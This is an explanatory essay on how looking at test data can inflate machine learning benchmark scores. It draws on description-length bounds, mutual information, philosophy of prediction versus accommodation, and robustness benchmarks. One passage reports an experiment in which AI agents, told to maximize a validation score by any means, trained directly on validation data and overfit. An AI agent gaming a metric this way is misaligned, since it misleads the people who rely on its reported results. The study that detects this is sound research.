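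This also means that most of her 11-point drop on the third forest is probably not an adaptivity gap, which is measured on fresh cases from the same source. But she chose the second forest to find out how well the classifier works in places nobody had prepared it for, and the informative scores for that purpose are 70% and 71%. One more forest is weak evidence, and the third may be harder than the others. To find out whether grey training helped there, she would have to score the original version on it too.

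She could have done all this in good faith. She investigated a disappointing result, found a plausible cause and fixed it, which is what Ng wishes more engineers would do. Her paper would probably mention the conversion to grey, and readers would find it sensible, but they could not tell that the test photographs had prompted it unless she said so. A year later, she might not remember that herself. Whether the 82% is a legitimate result depends on what she claims it shows.

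### Earlier names for the problem

*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011), a draft book about data compression as a scientific method, calls a similar mistake "manual overfitting". The main example is a story about Thomas, a bank analyst who wants to predict whether the dollar will rise against the yen. He has 500 days of data on 1,000 economic indicators. He also has a theorem showing that a rule which fits all the data will probably work on new days if it comes from a small enough family of candidate rules.

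Thomas finds such a rule, but his boss wants a stronger guarantee. So he tries other families, most of which contain no good rule, until a smaller family produces one. The theorem now seems to give him a better guarantee, but he notices that the new rule is almost identical to the old one. The theorem applies only if he chooses the family before he looks at the data, and by trying one family after another, he has in effect searched a much larger family by hand.

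This is mostly algorithmic adaptivity, despite its name. Thomas reacts to whether a family contains a rule that fits, as a program could, rather than spotting a pattern by studying the exchange rates. Burfoot argues that it makes no difference whether an algorithm or a human selects the hypothesis. That is right for selection by results, where one can at least try to count the candidates, but in the wildlife researcher's case there is no list of candidates to count.

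Burfoot also quotes a warning from the website of the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, a benchmark in which programs divide photographs into meaningful regions. Under this warning, algorithms should have no access to the test images, or to the human segmentations of them, until the researcher has finished designing and tuning. The wording restricts only the algorithm, but a researcher who studied the test photographs for ideas would clearly go against its purpose, since it covers the images as well as the segmentations, and design as well as tuning.

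He doubts that such a rule works, partly because people are likely to break it. Programmers normally write something, run it, look at what went wrong and try again, and a poor test score looks to them like a bug. A doctoral student whose method falls short of the best published score may not be allowed to graduate. He also objects that even if everyone obeyed the rule, researchers would publish the methods that did well on the test and drop the others, so the community as a whole would still select by test score.

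The term "overfitting by observer" comes from medicine. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, use it for studies that rely on cross-validation, a common technique when data are scarce. The researcher divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Each round is sound on its own, but if the researcher then adjusts the method to improve the average score and runs everything again, all the parts have influenced the design. They cite work in which such adjustments gave better-than-chance scores on randomly generated data. Here too the researcher responds mainly to scores, so the term only partly overlaps with human adaptivity.

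Ng's advice on large development sets separates human from algorithmic adaptivity. For a team with 5,000 development pictures and an error rate of 20%, he suggests choosing 500 at random as an "Eyeball" set, which should contain about 100 errors for people to inspect. The other 4,500 form a "Blackbox" set, which the team may use to tune settings and choose between models automatically, without looking at the pictures. The final test set is separate from both.

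People gain intuitions about the pictures they inspect, so Ng expects them to overfit the Eyeball set faster than the Blackbox set. If the Eyeball score improves much more than the Blackbox score, the team should replace the Eyeball set with fresh pictures. The comparison is fairly coarse at these set sizes, since chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 3.7 points.

Comparing scores on inspected and unseen test data also has a limitation, because it can reveal that a team has fitted its method to particular pictures but not that it has fitted the method to the source all the pictures share. If the wildlife researcher had inspected only 100 of her 1,000 photographs, her scores on those and on the other 900 would have risen together, because all the photographs were infrared.

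### Leakage, circular analysis and cheating

Data leakage usually means that a mistake in handling the data has let test information into the training process. Cappi and colleagues define it as the simplest case, where the same image is in both the training and test sets. Less obvious versions are also common. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that if scans of one patient are in both sets, a program can learn to recognize the patient instead of the disease. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds test samples that are near-duplicates of training samples, which a search for identical text does not catch.

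In circular analysis, researchers do the steps in the wrong order. Some studies that tried to diagnose ADHD from brain scans used the full dataset to select the most informative measurements before splitting it for cross-validation. The selection had already used the test cases, so the scores came out too high, which can happen even if no one looks at a scan.

An auditor with the code and the data can find both mistakes. The researchers can then correct the split, or repeat the selection within each training portion, and rerun the analysis. But in the wildlife example, the auditor would find only training photographs from the first forest and a line of code that turns them grey. The researcher wrote that line because of what they had seen in the test set, and the code does not record that reason.

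Cheating depends on what people know and what they have agreed to. The researcher with the lookup list cheats because he knows that his program cannot really identify those 120 animals. A participant who secretly listens to NIST's recordings cheats because they promised not to listen, even if what they learn is true of telephone calls in general. An engineer who listens to the same recordings as part of a development set breaks no rule and, by Ng's standards, is doing the job properly.

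## How much an insight can inflate a score

The wildlife researcher's improvement can be described in three words, "convert to grey", and the number of messages that short is limited. Counting those messages gives a bound on human adaptivity that holds however she came up with the idea. We can't count classifiers instead, because nobody can list every one she might have built if her test photographs had looked different.

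### Counting descriptions

Suppose she has to tell a colleague how to rebuild her method. The colleague knows nothing of the test set but may know everything else, including the training data and the original version of the classifier. The description length is the number of bits she needs, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With k bits there are 2ᵏ possible messages, so the colleague can end up with at most 2ᵏ different methods. If the two agreed on a language before anyone drew the test cases, those methods form a list fixed in advance. With 2ᵏ methods on the list, the union bound's 95% margin is

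t = √( (k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n )

The first term dominates for all but the shortest messages, so the adaptivity gap is at most of order √(k/n). Arora and Zhang (2021) call this result folklore in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*.

For 10 bits and 10,000 test cases, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.7 = 10.6, so t ≈ √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin is the same for 1,000 methods fixed in advance, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 methods. For 400 bits, the margin is about 12 percentage points.

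A person who looks at test photographs takes in millions of bits, but only the very few that end up in the method can inflate its score. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the probability that a result is misleading is at most β for each fixed message, it is at most 2ᵏβ when someone chooses a k-bit message after studying the data. Their proof treats every step of an analysis as an algorithm, but the algorithm can represent a human analyst's choices, and nobody has to write it down. Message lengths add up, so a 5-bit insight and a choice among 32 settings, which is another 5 bits, total 10 bits.

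Unlike the number of queries, description length distinguishes the two wildlife researchers. If her conversion to grey is one of about 50 standard preprocessing steps, naming it takes 6 bits, and the margin with 1,000 photographs is 6.3 points. Her score of 82% therefore means, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy of at least 75.7% on photographs from the second forest. The man with the lookup list has to describe 120 labels. With ten kinds of animal, each label takes more than 3 bits, so he needs about 400 bits, not counting those that specify which photograph each label belongs to. His margin is at least 37 points, well above a false gain of 12.

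The language has to be chosen before he sees the test, though. Otherwise, he could invent one in which a single bit stands for his entire list.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

It is less obvious how to describe a modern neural network briefly. ResNet-34, a well-known image classifier, has about 20 million parameters, so a bound based on the number of parameters is useless. The program that trains it is shorter but calls on software libraries. Arora (2021), in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, points out that the description would have to include these libraries too, because people wrote some of them after the test set came out and may have been influenced by it.

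Arora and Zhang instead count the information a scientific referee would need to reproduce the result. The referee has the training set and trains a new network from fresh random starting values, so the description has to include the recipe but not the parameters, which training produces.

The length of the description depends on what the referee knows, and a referee who had never heard of calculus would need a very long one. Arora and Zhang require a referee who is informed, knowing everything humanity knew up to the moment the test set was created, and unbiased, knowing nothing discovered since. The name Rip van Winkle's Razor comes from the story of a man who falls asleep for twenty years.

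Momentum, a way of smoothing the steps a network takes during training, was familiar long before the ImageNet test set. The instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is therefore enough, and the explanation is free. Batch normalization came later. It rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of images. It may have become popular precisely because it raised scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, so a referee who already knew about it would not be independent of the test set. The description has to spell it out:

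BN(x) = b + g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + 0.01)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, and the network learns b and g. Arora and Zhang turn the formula into a diagram of 12 symbols joined by 12 arrows. Describing the arrows takes 60 bits and describing what the symbols mean takes 33, so the whole definition takes roughly 100 bits. They count one bit per character for the parts in English, because English text is very predictable.

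They apply the method to two networks, using the 50,000 ImageNet images on which most researchers report their scores. An answer counts as an error only if the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The table gives upper limits on the true error at 95% confidence, with the description lengths in brackets.

| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.49% | 5.29% |
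| Upper limit if the referee knows AlexNet | 7.39% (426 bits) | 8.08% (362 bits) |
| Upper limit if the referee does not know AlexNet | 8.49% (729 bits) | 9.55% (741 bits) |

AlexNet is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its designers developed it on the 2010 data, and their paper was due before the contest began, so there is a decent case for letting the referee know about it. Both later networks use its procedures for varying the training images and for testing, so their descriptions are much shorter when the referee already knows AlexNet.

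The simple formula above would give ResNet-152 a margin of 5.5 points at 426 bits. Arora and Zhang reduce it to 2.9 points by replacing Hoeffding's worst case with a term proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. The margin is smaller because an error rate near zero fluctuates less from sample to sample than one near 50%.

This is a big improvement on the worst-case theory of repeated scoring. Arora estimates that people have tested 10 to 100 million models on ImageNet, and with that many adaptive queries the worst-case margin is far above 100 points. Still, 7.39% is an upper bound, not an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention that some researchers respond to adaptivity by giving up claims about scores and defending only claims about rankings, but the margin is also too wide to rank these two networks, whose test errors differ by only 0.8 points.

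### Who counts the bits

Rip van Winkle is imaginary, so Arora and Zhang had to guess what he would understand. They wrote the descriptions themselves, years after the test set came out, and chose his vocabulary, which includes 25 mathematical operations and ten types of network layer. Everything in the vocabulary is supposed to be independent of the test set, but they knew which words their descriptions would need. They also had to make judgement calls, such as including a training method from December 2012, after the contest, because its original paper did not experiment on ImageNet.

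They also try counting English at 10 bits per word, which assumes that a controlled vocabulary of 875 words, like the one used in aircraft maintenance manuals, would suffice. ResNet-152 then needs 556 bits with AlexNet and 1,032 without, and the limits rise to 7.89% and 9.49%. In his talk, Arora counted about 2,500 bits for the smaller ResNet-34 and put its gap at under 7 points. The counts for rather similar networks differ by a factor of almost six. Because the margin grows with the square root of the length, it changes by a factor of only about 2.4, which is a concern but doesn't invalidate the limits.

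A language model could count the bits. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) measures the length of a prompt by its probability under a language model, so a prompt with probability 1/1,000 is about 10 bits long. Strange phrases take more bits than ordinary ones, and nobody has to decide what a referee would find obvious. However, the language model must not have learned from the test set, or it could assign a high probability to a suspicious prompt.

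In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test whether an AI agent can rebuild a method from a short prompt. One agent searches for a good method on each of eight datasets, using scores on a validation set. Another condenses the first agent's strategy into 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent then tries to rebuild the method from only this prompt and the training data. With 32 tokens, it matched the original validation score to within 5%, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 methods that had each been the best found so far. With an empty prompt, it did about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

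The formal bound is much weaker than one might expect from this result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, which gives a margin of roughly 20 points on 5,000 cases. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose and treat the number of tokens as a rough proxy for description length.

Their referee is also informed but hardly unbiased. One prompt for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, simply asks for a network "with BatchNorm". Describing BatchNorm to Rip van Winkle would have taken 100 bits. Bertran and colleagues discuss the related danger that the language model memorized validation data before the experiment. They argue against it on the grounds that the first agent had to search for its best methods and that very short prompts failed. But for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they made both the validation set and the final check by splitting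 the standard evaluation data in half. If earlier researchers had fitted their techniques to those images, scores on both halves would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the inflation. The experiment therefore measures only the adaptivity that the agents added, not any already present in the techniques they took from earlier research.

### Insights that any sample would have given

The 6-bit margin would be the same if the wildlife researcher had chosen grey because of some quirk of her 1,000 photographs. In fact, almost any 1,000 photographs from that forest would have been infrared and led her to the same idea. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that takes this into account. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Let T be the method she chooses and φ the scores that all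 the methods she might have chosen would get on the test set. Then

average gap ≤ √( I(T; φ) / 2n )

where I(T; φ) is the mutual information in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. If she chooses the method without any influence from the test set, I is zero and so is the average gap. Suppose she would convert to grey for 99% of the possible samples and make one other change for the remaining 1%. Her choice then carries at most 0.08 bits, and the average gap is at most about half a point. The ordinary sampling error remains, since the bound concerns only the average over many possible test sets.

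Russo and Zou apply this to people who look at plots. A plot could reveal every data point, but a person usually takes away one or two striking features, such as the number of clusters. When the clusters are real, nearly every sample shows the same number, so the analyst learns something useful about the source of the data but almost nothing about the noise in this sample.

The bound also depends on what the information is about. In another of their examples, a researcher keeps the biological markers that vary most and then reports their averages. Her choice depends entirely on the data, but the filtering adds no bias to the averages because, for bell-curve data, a sample's variance is independent of its mean.

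All this supports the intuition that a true and obvious insight does little harm to a same-distribution claim. But the harm is hard to quantify for a real person. We can count description length from the finished method, but mutual information depends on what she would have done with photographs she never saw.

The gap can also be small on average but occasionally large. Dwork and colleagues address this with max-information, the smallest k such that learning the message never makes any particular dataset more than 2ᵏ times as probable as before. One bit of max-information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million error to at most two in a million, whereas one bit of mutual information could raise it to about 2.5%.

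Approximate max-information, which ignores some very unlikely outcomes, covers both short descriptions and differential privacy, and the amounts add up over successive steps. One guarantee could therefore cover an analyst who writes down a short conclusion from the test data and then queries the same data through a differentially private algorithm. The guarantee holds only if her later queries depend on the written conclusion and not on anything else she remembers seeing.

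### Analysts who forget

Memory is the subject of Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The worst-case theory assumes an analyst who remembers every score and combines them all perfectly, as in the leaderboard attack. Zrnic and Hardt model more ordinary people. Their analyst has a state of mind h, which changes with each new answer a, and chooses the next query from h alone:

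hₜ = ψₜ(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

A "progressive" analyst has a recency bias. At each step, the effect of older evidence on her state of mind shrinks to at most λ times its previous size, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, each new score shifts her state by at most its own size, and her memory is no finer than steps of 0.01, then an old score no longer makes a difference after eight steps. With λ = 0.9, this takes 66 steps. Only a limited number of recent scores affect her at any time, so the error grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for methods fixed in advance. As λ approaches 1, the error can again be as large as in the worst case.

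A "conservative" analyst instead has an anchoring bias and gives less and less weight to new evidence. If the organisers also add noise to the answers, her error grows just as slowly with the number of queries.

A short memory alone does not guarantee these results. An analyst who can consult only her last few queries and answers can still overfit as badly as anyone, since she could record older answers in the queries themselves. Without the coarse steps, tiny traces of old scores could also remain in her memory, and either kind of analyst could exploit them. Zrnic and Hardt consider coarse memory realistic because people usually look at only the first few digits of a result.

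Arora and Zhang call the idea interesting but untestable, and complain that it gives no guidance on how to avoid or detect overfitting. It also applies better to scores than to insights. The wildlife researcher may forget her photographs within a year, but the line of code that converts images to grey will still be in her program and in the programs of everyone who copies it.

### Small test sets and other sources

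With 200 test cases, even a single method fixed in advance has a margin of 9.6 points. A 6-bit insight raises it to 14 points and a 10-bit insight to 16. At 400 bits the margin is 84 points, too wide to be useful. To keep it below 20 points, the description can't exceed 17 bits, which is less than two words at Arora and Zhang's higher rate. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tries to get useful bounds in this situation by starting from more informative priors, in effect better advance guesses about which prompts will win. If the guess is good, the winning prompt takes few bits to describe, but the guess has to be made without using the test data.

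Rebuilding a method from a short prompt can still expose crude overfitting on a test this small. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. The CIFAR-10 validation set had only 200 images, some deliberately mislabeled. Across all eight tasks, 38 of the 102 best-so-far methods scored over 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data. Fresh agents rebuilding the methods from 128-token prompts fell short of the validation score for each of those 38, and for 6 of the other 64.

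The theorem does not explain why the check worked, because 128 tokens at up to 17 bits each can encode the labels of all 200 images several times over. The check worked because the prompts contained training recipes instead of answers, and the fresh agents had no test images to match answers to. The overfitted methods were also easy to detect, since they had trained directly on the validation data.

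A larger test set narrows all these margins, but only for new cases from the same source. Arora and Zhang recommend their method for rare or one-off phenomena, such as stock prices, for which nobody can collect a second test set. They assume in their proof that the test cases are independent draws from a single source, but an investor doesn't know whether next year's prices will come from the same source as last year's.

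The wildlife researcher scored 71% in the third forest, below the 75.7% that her 6-bit description guarantees, but the guarantee covers only the second forest. Her description was short because one fact, that the camera was infrared, applied to every photograph there. An insight like that takes few bits to describe and can raise the score a great deal, but it may not help at all in a forest with a different camera.

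## Whether looking at the test data invalidates the result

Suppose a researcher opens a test file, sees that many of the photographs have black borders, adds a step that crops them off, and reports a higher score. A strict reader could reject the score with this argument:

1. A test score supports a claim about new cases only if the method's design did not depend on the test cases.
2. A researcher who has seen the test cases makes design choices that depend on them.
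3. Nobody records that dependence, so nobody can subtract its effect from the score.

The conclusion that the score does not support any claim about new cases follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 rules out the obvious reply, which is that we could estimate how much looking at the test data helped and correct the score for it.

Philosophers of science have had much the same argument about theories since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been built to. Predictivists hold that a theory gains more support from facts it predicts than from facts it accommodates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who replied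 that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In these terms, a researcher who designs a method around the test cases is accommodating them.

### Must the design be independent of the test?

Premise 1 resembles the most extreme form of predictivism, which holds that a theory gets no support at all from evidence its author used to build it. Ronald Giere defended this view in 1984, arguing that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". According to *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013), the view has since lost its following. A simple example from Colin Howson shows why. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and finds that 30% are black. They then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built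 from them.

Claims about accuracy have the same form. Researchers usually run the test, get 90%, and then claim that the classifier is about 90% accurate, rather than predicting that figure beforehand.

Deborah Mayo, another philosopher of science, asks how likely a hypothesis would be to pass its test if it were false. Suppose a teacher adds up a class's exam scores and announces the average. The average was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. So it passes a demanding test, even though the teacher took it straight from the data. Mayo contrasts this with a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found some strong ones, but with so many comparisons a few would probably have turned up by chance.

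The two cases differ in how easily luck could have produced the fit, and for a benchmark the bounds in bits quantify this. If the cropping step was one of 64 things the researcher might have done, the 95% margin on 10,000 test cases widens from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. That is harmless for a claim that the method gets about 90% right, but not for a claim that it beats a rival by half a point. The count of possible choices also has to include whatever the researcher borrowed from earlier users of the same test set. Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A score can support a claim about new cases as long as the design depended on the test so little that luck can't explain the result.

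### Choices the researcher might have made anyway

The researcher may respond to premise 2 that they would have cropped the borders anyway. If so, the choice did not depend on the test data, even though they made it after looking.

The philosopher John Worrall offers a way to judge such answers without knowing what the researcher was thinking. He asks whether a scientist needed a piece of evidence to arrive at the theory, not whether they used it. If the camera's manual mentions the black border, a designer could have decided to crop it out from the manual alone, so it doesn't matter that this researcher learned of the border from the test file.

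But this defence is too easy to make in hindsight. Nearly every standard technique has a sensible rationale, so a researcher can find a reason, independent of the test data, for whichever one did best on the test. The manual may also list lens distortion, poor colour in low light and a date stamp in the corner. The researcher learned which of these problems was worth fixing by looking at the test photographs, and could not have learned it from the manual.

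People are also bad at knowing their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Gardner's point that a theorist may tailor a theory to a known fact without realizing it. He would therefore treat a fact as a prediction only if the theorist did not know it when formulating the theory. In doubtful cases, Douglas and Magnus are content to presume that the theory was made to accommodate the fact, because accommodated evidence still gives a theory some support. Readers of benchmark results should likewise assume that a researcher who looked at the test data was influenced by it, and then ask how much that influence could have affected the result.

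### Whether the history of a method matters

Some philosophers would reject premise 3 as irrelevant. A program's accuracy on new cases depends on its code and parameters, not on what its author was thinking. Jarrett Leplin similarly objects that a theory's standing should not depend on the theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever". *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses a sharper version of the objection from Alan Musgrave, who thought it absurd that evidence could support a theory for one scientist and not for another just because only one of them had used the evidence to reach it.

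Suppose two teams submit identical programs, and only one team has looked at the test data. Both programs will do equally well on new cases. The team that never looked has given the program a clean test, and anyone who knows about that test can rely on it, whichever copy they use. If only the team that looked had submitted the program, the reader would have to wonder whether it would score as well on other cases. Whether a team looked at the test data is therefore evidence about the program, and it matters less as the reader learns more from other sources.

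Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, develop this idea with two imaginary scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data first and builds a theory that fits it. Both have to deal with noise, so a theory that fits too closely will predict badly. One standard way of balancing fit against complexity is the Akaike score of a model M:

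log Pr( data | L(M) ) − k

Here L(M) is the version of the model that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter nearly always improves the fit a little, but it is worth adding only if it raises the first term by more than 1.

If a reader can calculate this score for both theories, it makes no difference that Penny predicted what Annie accommodated. If the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it has no guard against overfitting. In their example, Marsha does nothing wrong when she measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres off the tape, and accommodates that measurement by concluding that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

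The reader of a benchmark result usually lacks the information to calculate a fair score, even with the finished program, because the parameter count k includes only the parameters that the fitting procedure adjusts and omits any choices a person made in their head.

Roger White thinks prediction would keep some of its value even for a fully informed reader, because scientists can never be quite sure how reliably they judge evidence, and a successful prediction is some evidence that they judge it reliably. By contrast, Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, finds it mysterious that a hypothesis should gain anything from its origins alone. He also argues that accommodation has an advantage, because a scientist who can still change the theory has less reason to fake the data. This advantage matters little when somebody else made the test set, but it could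 matter when a company reports results on a test it wrote.

People who think it doesn't matter how a result was reached would probably still object if a researcher lied about it. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that evidence. If prediction and accommodation were worth the same, her lie would be about something scientifically unimportant. A researcher who studies the test file and then describes it as untouched does much the same thing. The remedy is to disclose that the file was studied, because a reader who knows that the test photographs prompted the cropping step can at least allow for it.

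Premise 3 is therefore right that nobody can recover the full influence of looking, but a same-distribution claim doesn't require that. The reader needs only a limit on how much looking could have inflated the score, which a short description and a large test set can together provide. A second score on fresh cases from the same source would also be enough. With a small test set and no fresh cases, the strict reader has a good argument.

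### When an insight counts as knowledge

One objection to the whole argument is that looking at the test data can teach the researcher something true about the domain. If every camera of this type adds a black border, cropping it off will help on all future photographs from the same source, and it seems wrong to call this overfitting.

This objection succeeds for the same-distribution claim. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if the task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. The objection fails for the unforeseen-conditions claim, even if the insight is true, because that claim is about how well the method works when nobody has supplied the insight. The wildlife researcher's 82% is good evidence about new infrared photographs from the second forest, but very weak evidence about forests she hasn't studied, because she studied the second forest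 before she built the classifier.

Worrall draws a similar line between the core of a theory and the details that scientists fill in from data. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. If we assume that light is a wave, the spacing supports the version of the theory with that wavelength, but it does not support the assumption itself. Worrall contrasts this with the way planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which he regards as a straightforward consequence of Copernicus's theory, since we watch the other planets from a moving one. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles and adjust them to fit. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's central idea, even though astronomers had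 known about the motion for centuries.

In the cropping example, the test photographs filled in a detail, so the score is evidence that the finished classifier works on photographs from that source, but not that this way of building classifiers works with unfamiliar cameras. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, in *Introduction Novel Predictions*, summarize a criticism of Worrall by Samuel Schindler, who finds two separate accounts in Worrall's work, one about which evidence the theorist used and one about filling in details, and rejects both. Schindler argues instead that predictions count for more only in some contexts, when they show that a theory has correctly identified how the facts are connected.

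Hitchcock and Sober's defence of accommodation does not extend to the broader claim either. Douglas and Magnus object that cases like Marsha's desk involve only inferring a quantity from measurements, and that the width of a desk is "far from being a theory of anything". A precaution against overfitting protects conclusions about more data of the same kind, but not conclusions about different cases, such as a desk in the next room made of a material that swells in the damp.

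### How a developer can buy a score

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization, the usual notion in machine learning, is success on situations that the system itself has not encountered. It ignores any knowledge that the developers put into the system. Developer-aware generalization is success on situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

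Chollet cares about the difference because developers can "buy" skill, for example by supplying the answer themselves. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that when developers can study the tasks in such a test, they can solve the general form of the problem and write the solution as a program. In his view, the developers have then passed the test, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

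The other way to gain skill is to use more data. A simple table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one can play any video game well, if its builders can generate enough examples. Chollet's example of a system trained on enormous amounts of data is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

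Chollet also proposes a measure of how much of a solution a system starts with:

P = ( H(S) − H(S | I) ) / H(S)

H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that performs the task well enough, and H(S | I) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can also use the initial system I. If a solution takes 1,000 bits and the developers have built in enough of it that the system needs only 100 more, P is 0.9. His measure of intelligence divides skill, weighted by how much generalization the task demands, by prior knowledge plus experience, so a score that comes from extensive built-in knowledge or training counts for little.

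Unlike the description lengths used to bound overfitting, this measure counts all relevant knowledge, whatever its source. Knowing a simple, true fact about the domain can therefore remove most of the intended difficulty from a test of unforeseen conditions, while barely weakening a claim about performance on data from the same distribution.

Chollet concedes that nobody can measure P fully in practice. He recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and testing them on tasks their developers do not know in advance, which is why his ARC benchmark keeps some of its puzzles private. Adding more tasks is not enough if the developers know what they are. Generating new levels of a game is not enough either if the developers have the level generator, because they can produce as much practice material as they like.

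His requirement is imprecise, however. Every developer of a vision system has seen fog, and it is unclear how much a situation must differ from what developers know to count as new to them. The requirement is also stricter than some users need. A company that keeps engineers on call to retrain its system whenever a new kind of camera appears relies on the system and the engineers together, and can reasonably judge them together. The requirement matters most when the system will run without engineers to retrain it.

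### What happened to the gains on ImageNet-C

Scores on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, may be inflated because augmentations tend to help more on corruptions they resemble. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C to measure how much of that benefit carries over.

They made 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise patterns, colour distortions and shapes that hide part of the picture. They selected the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C in a neural network's internal description of images, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network found both benchmarks about equally hard. They fixed this selection procedure before looking at how the augmentations performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular augmentation perform badly. The table gives results for ResNet-50,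 a standard network. The last column gives the improvement over ordinary training on the new corruptions as a share of the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
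| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to square patches of the training images, closely resembles the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. It cut error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, had almost the same error as Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C, but its error was 4.2 points lower on the new corruptions.

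Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions were harder for any robust model by testing five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture. These models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent rise. Resemblance may not be the whole explanation, though. Training on images repainted in the style of artworks also lost two thirds of its benefit, although such images do not look much like any of the corruptions.

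The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. If two of the ten corruptions were left out, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, so almost all of its apparently robust gain came from those two. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only about 2 points on scattered dark sparkles.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness as a second learning problem, in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. ImageNet-C is then a very small test set, because it has only 15 corruptions, despite its 50,000 photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 15 has a margin of error of 35 percentage points, even for a single method fixed in advance. The 15 corruptions are not a random sample, so even that margin does not strictly apply. Testing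 on unseen photographs would not help, because the researchers would still know the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose using some types of corruption for development and holding out dissimilar types for the final test.

Still, three of the four augmentation schemes in the table kept more than half of their gain. Designers who knew the list of corruptions produced methods that also helped somewhat with corruptions that were not on it. Knowledge of the test made the original scores misleading about performance in unforeseen conditions, but the scores were still some evidence even for that claim.

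### Later robustness tests

*ImageNet-D* (2024), a harder test, uses pictures of objects generated by a diffusion model, a type of AI image generator. Four augmentation methods that improve scores on ImageNet-C, including AugMix and DeepAugment, did no better than the baseline on these pictures, and some did worse. The failure is less surprising given that these methods vary low-level features such as colour and texture, and a generated picture can differ from ordinary photographs in many other ways.

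Some researchers now report results for held-out types of corruption separately. *RESBev* (2026) describes a method for making bird's-eye-view perception more robust. Driving systems use this kind of perception to map their surroundings from camera images. The method trains on five disturbances, including fog, excessive brightness and lost frames, and is tested on those and five others, including snow, darkness and a camera crash. The held-out results measure system-centric generalization, which is how well the system handles disturbances it did not train on. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle unexpected ones, because the developers chose both lists and most of the held-out disturbances resemble one used in training, as snow resembles fog.

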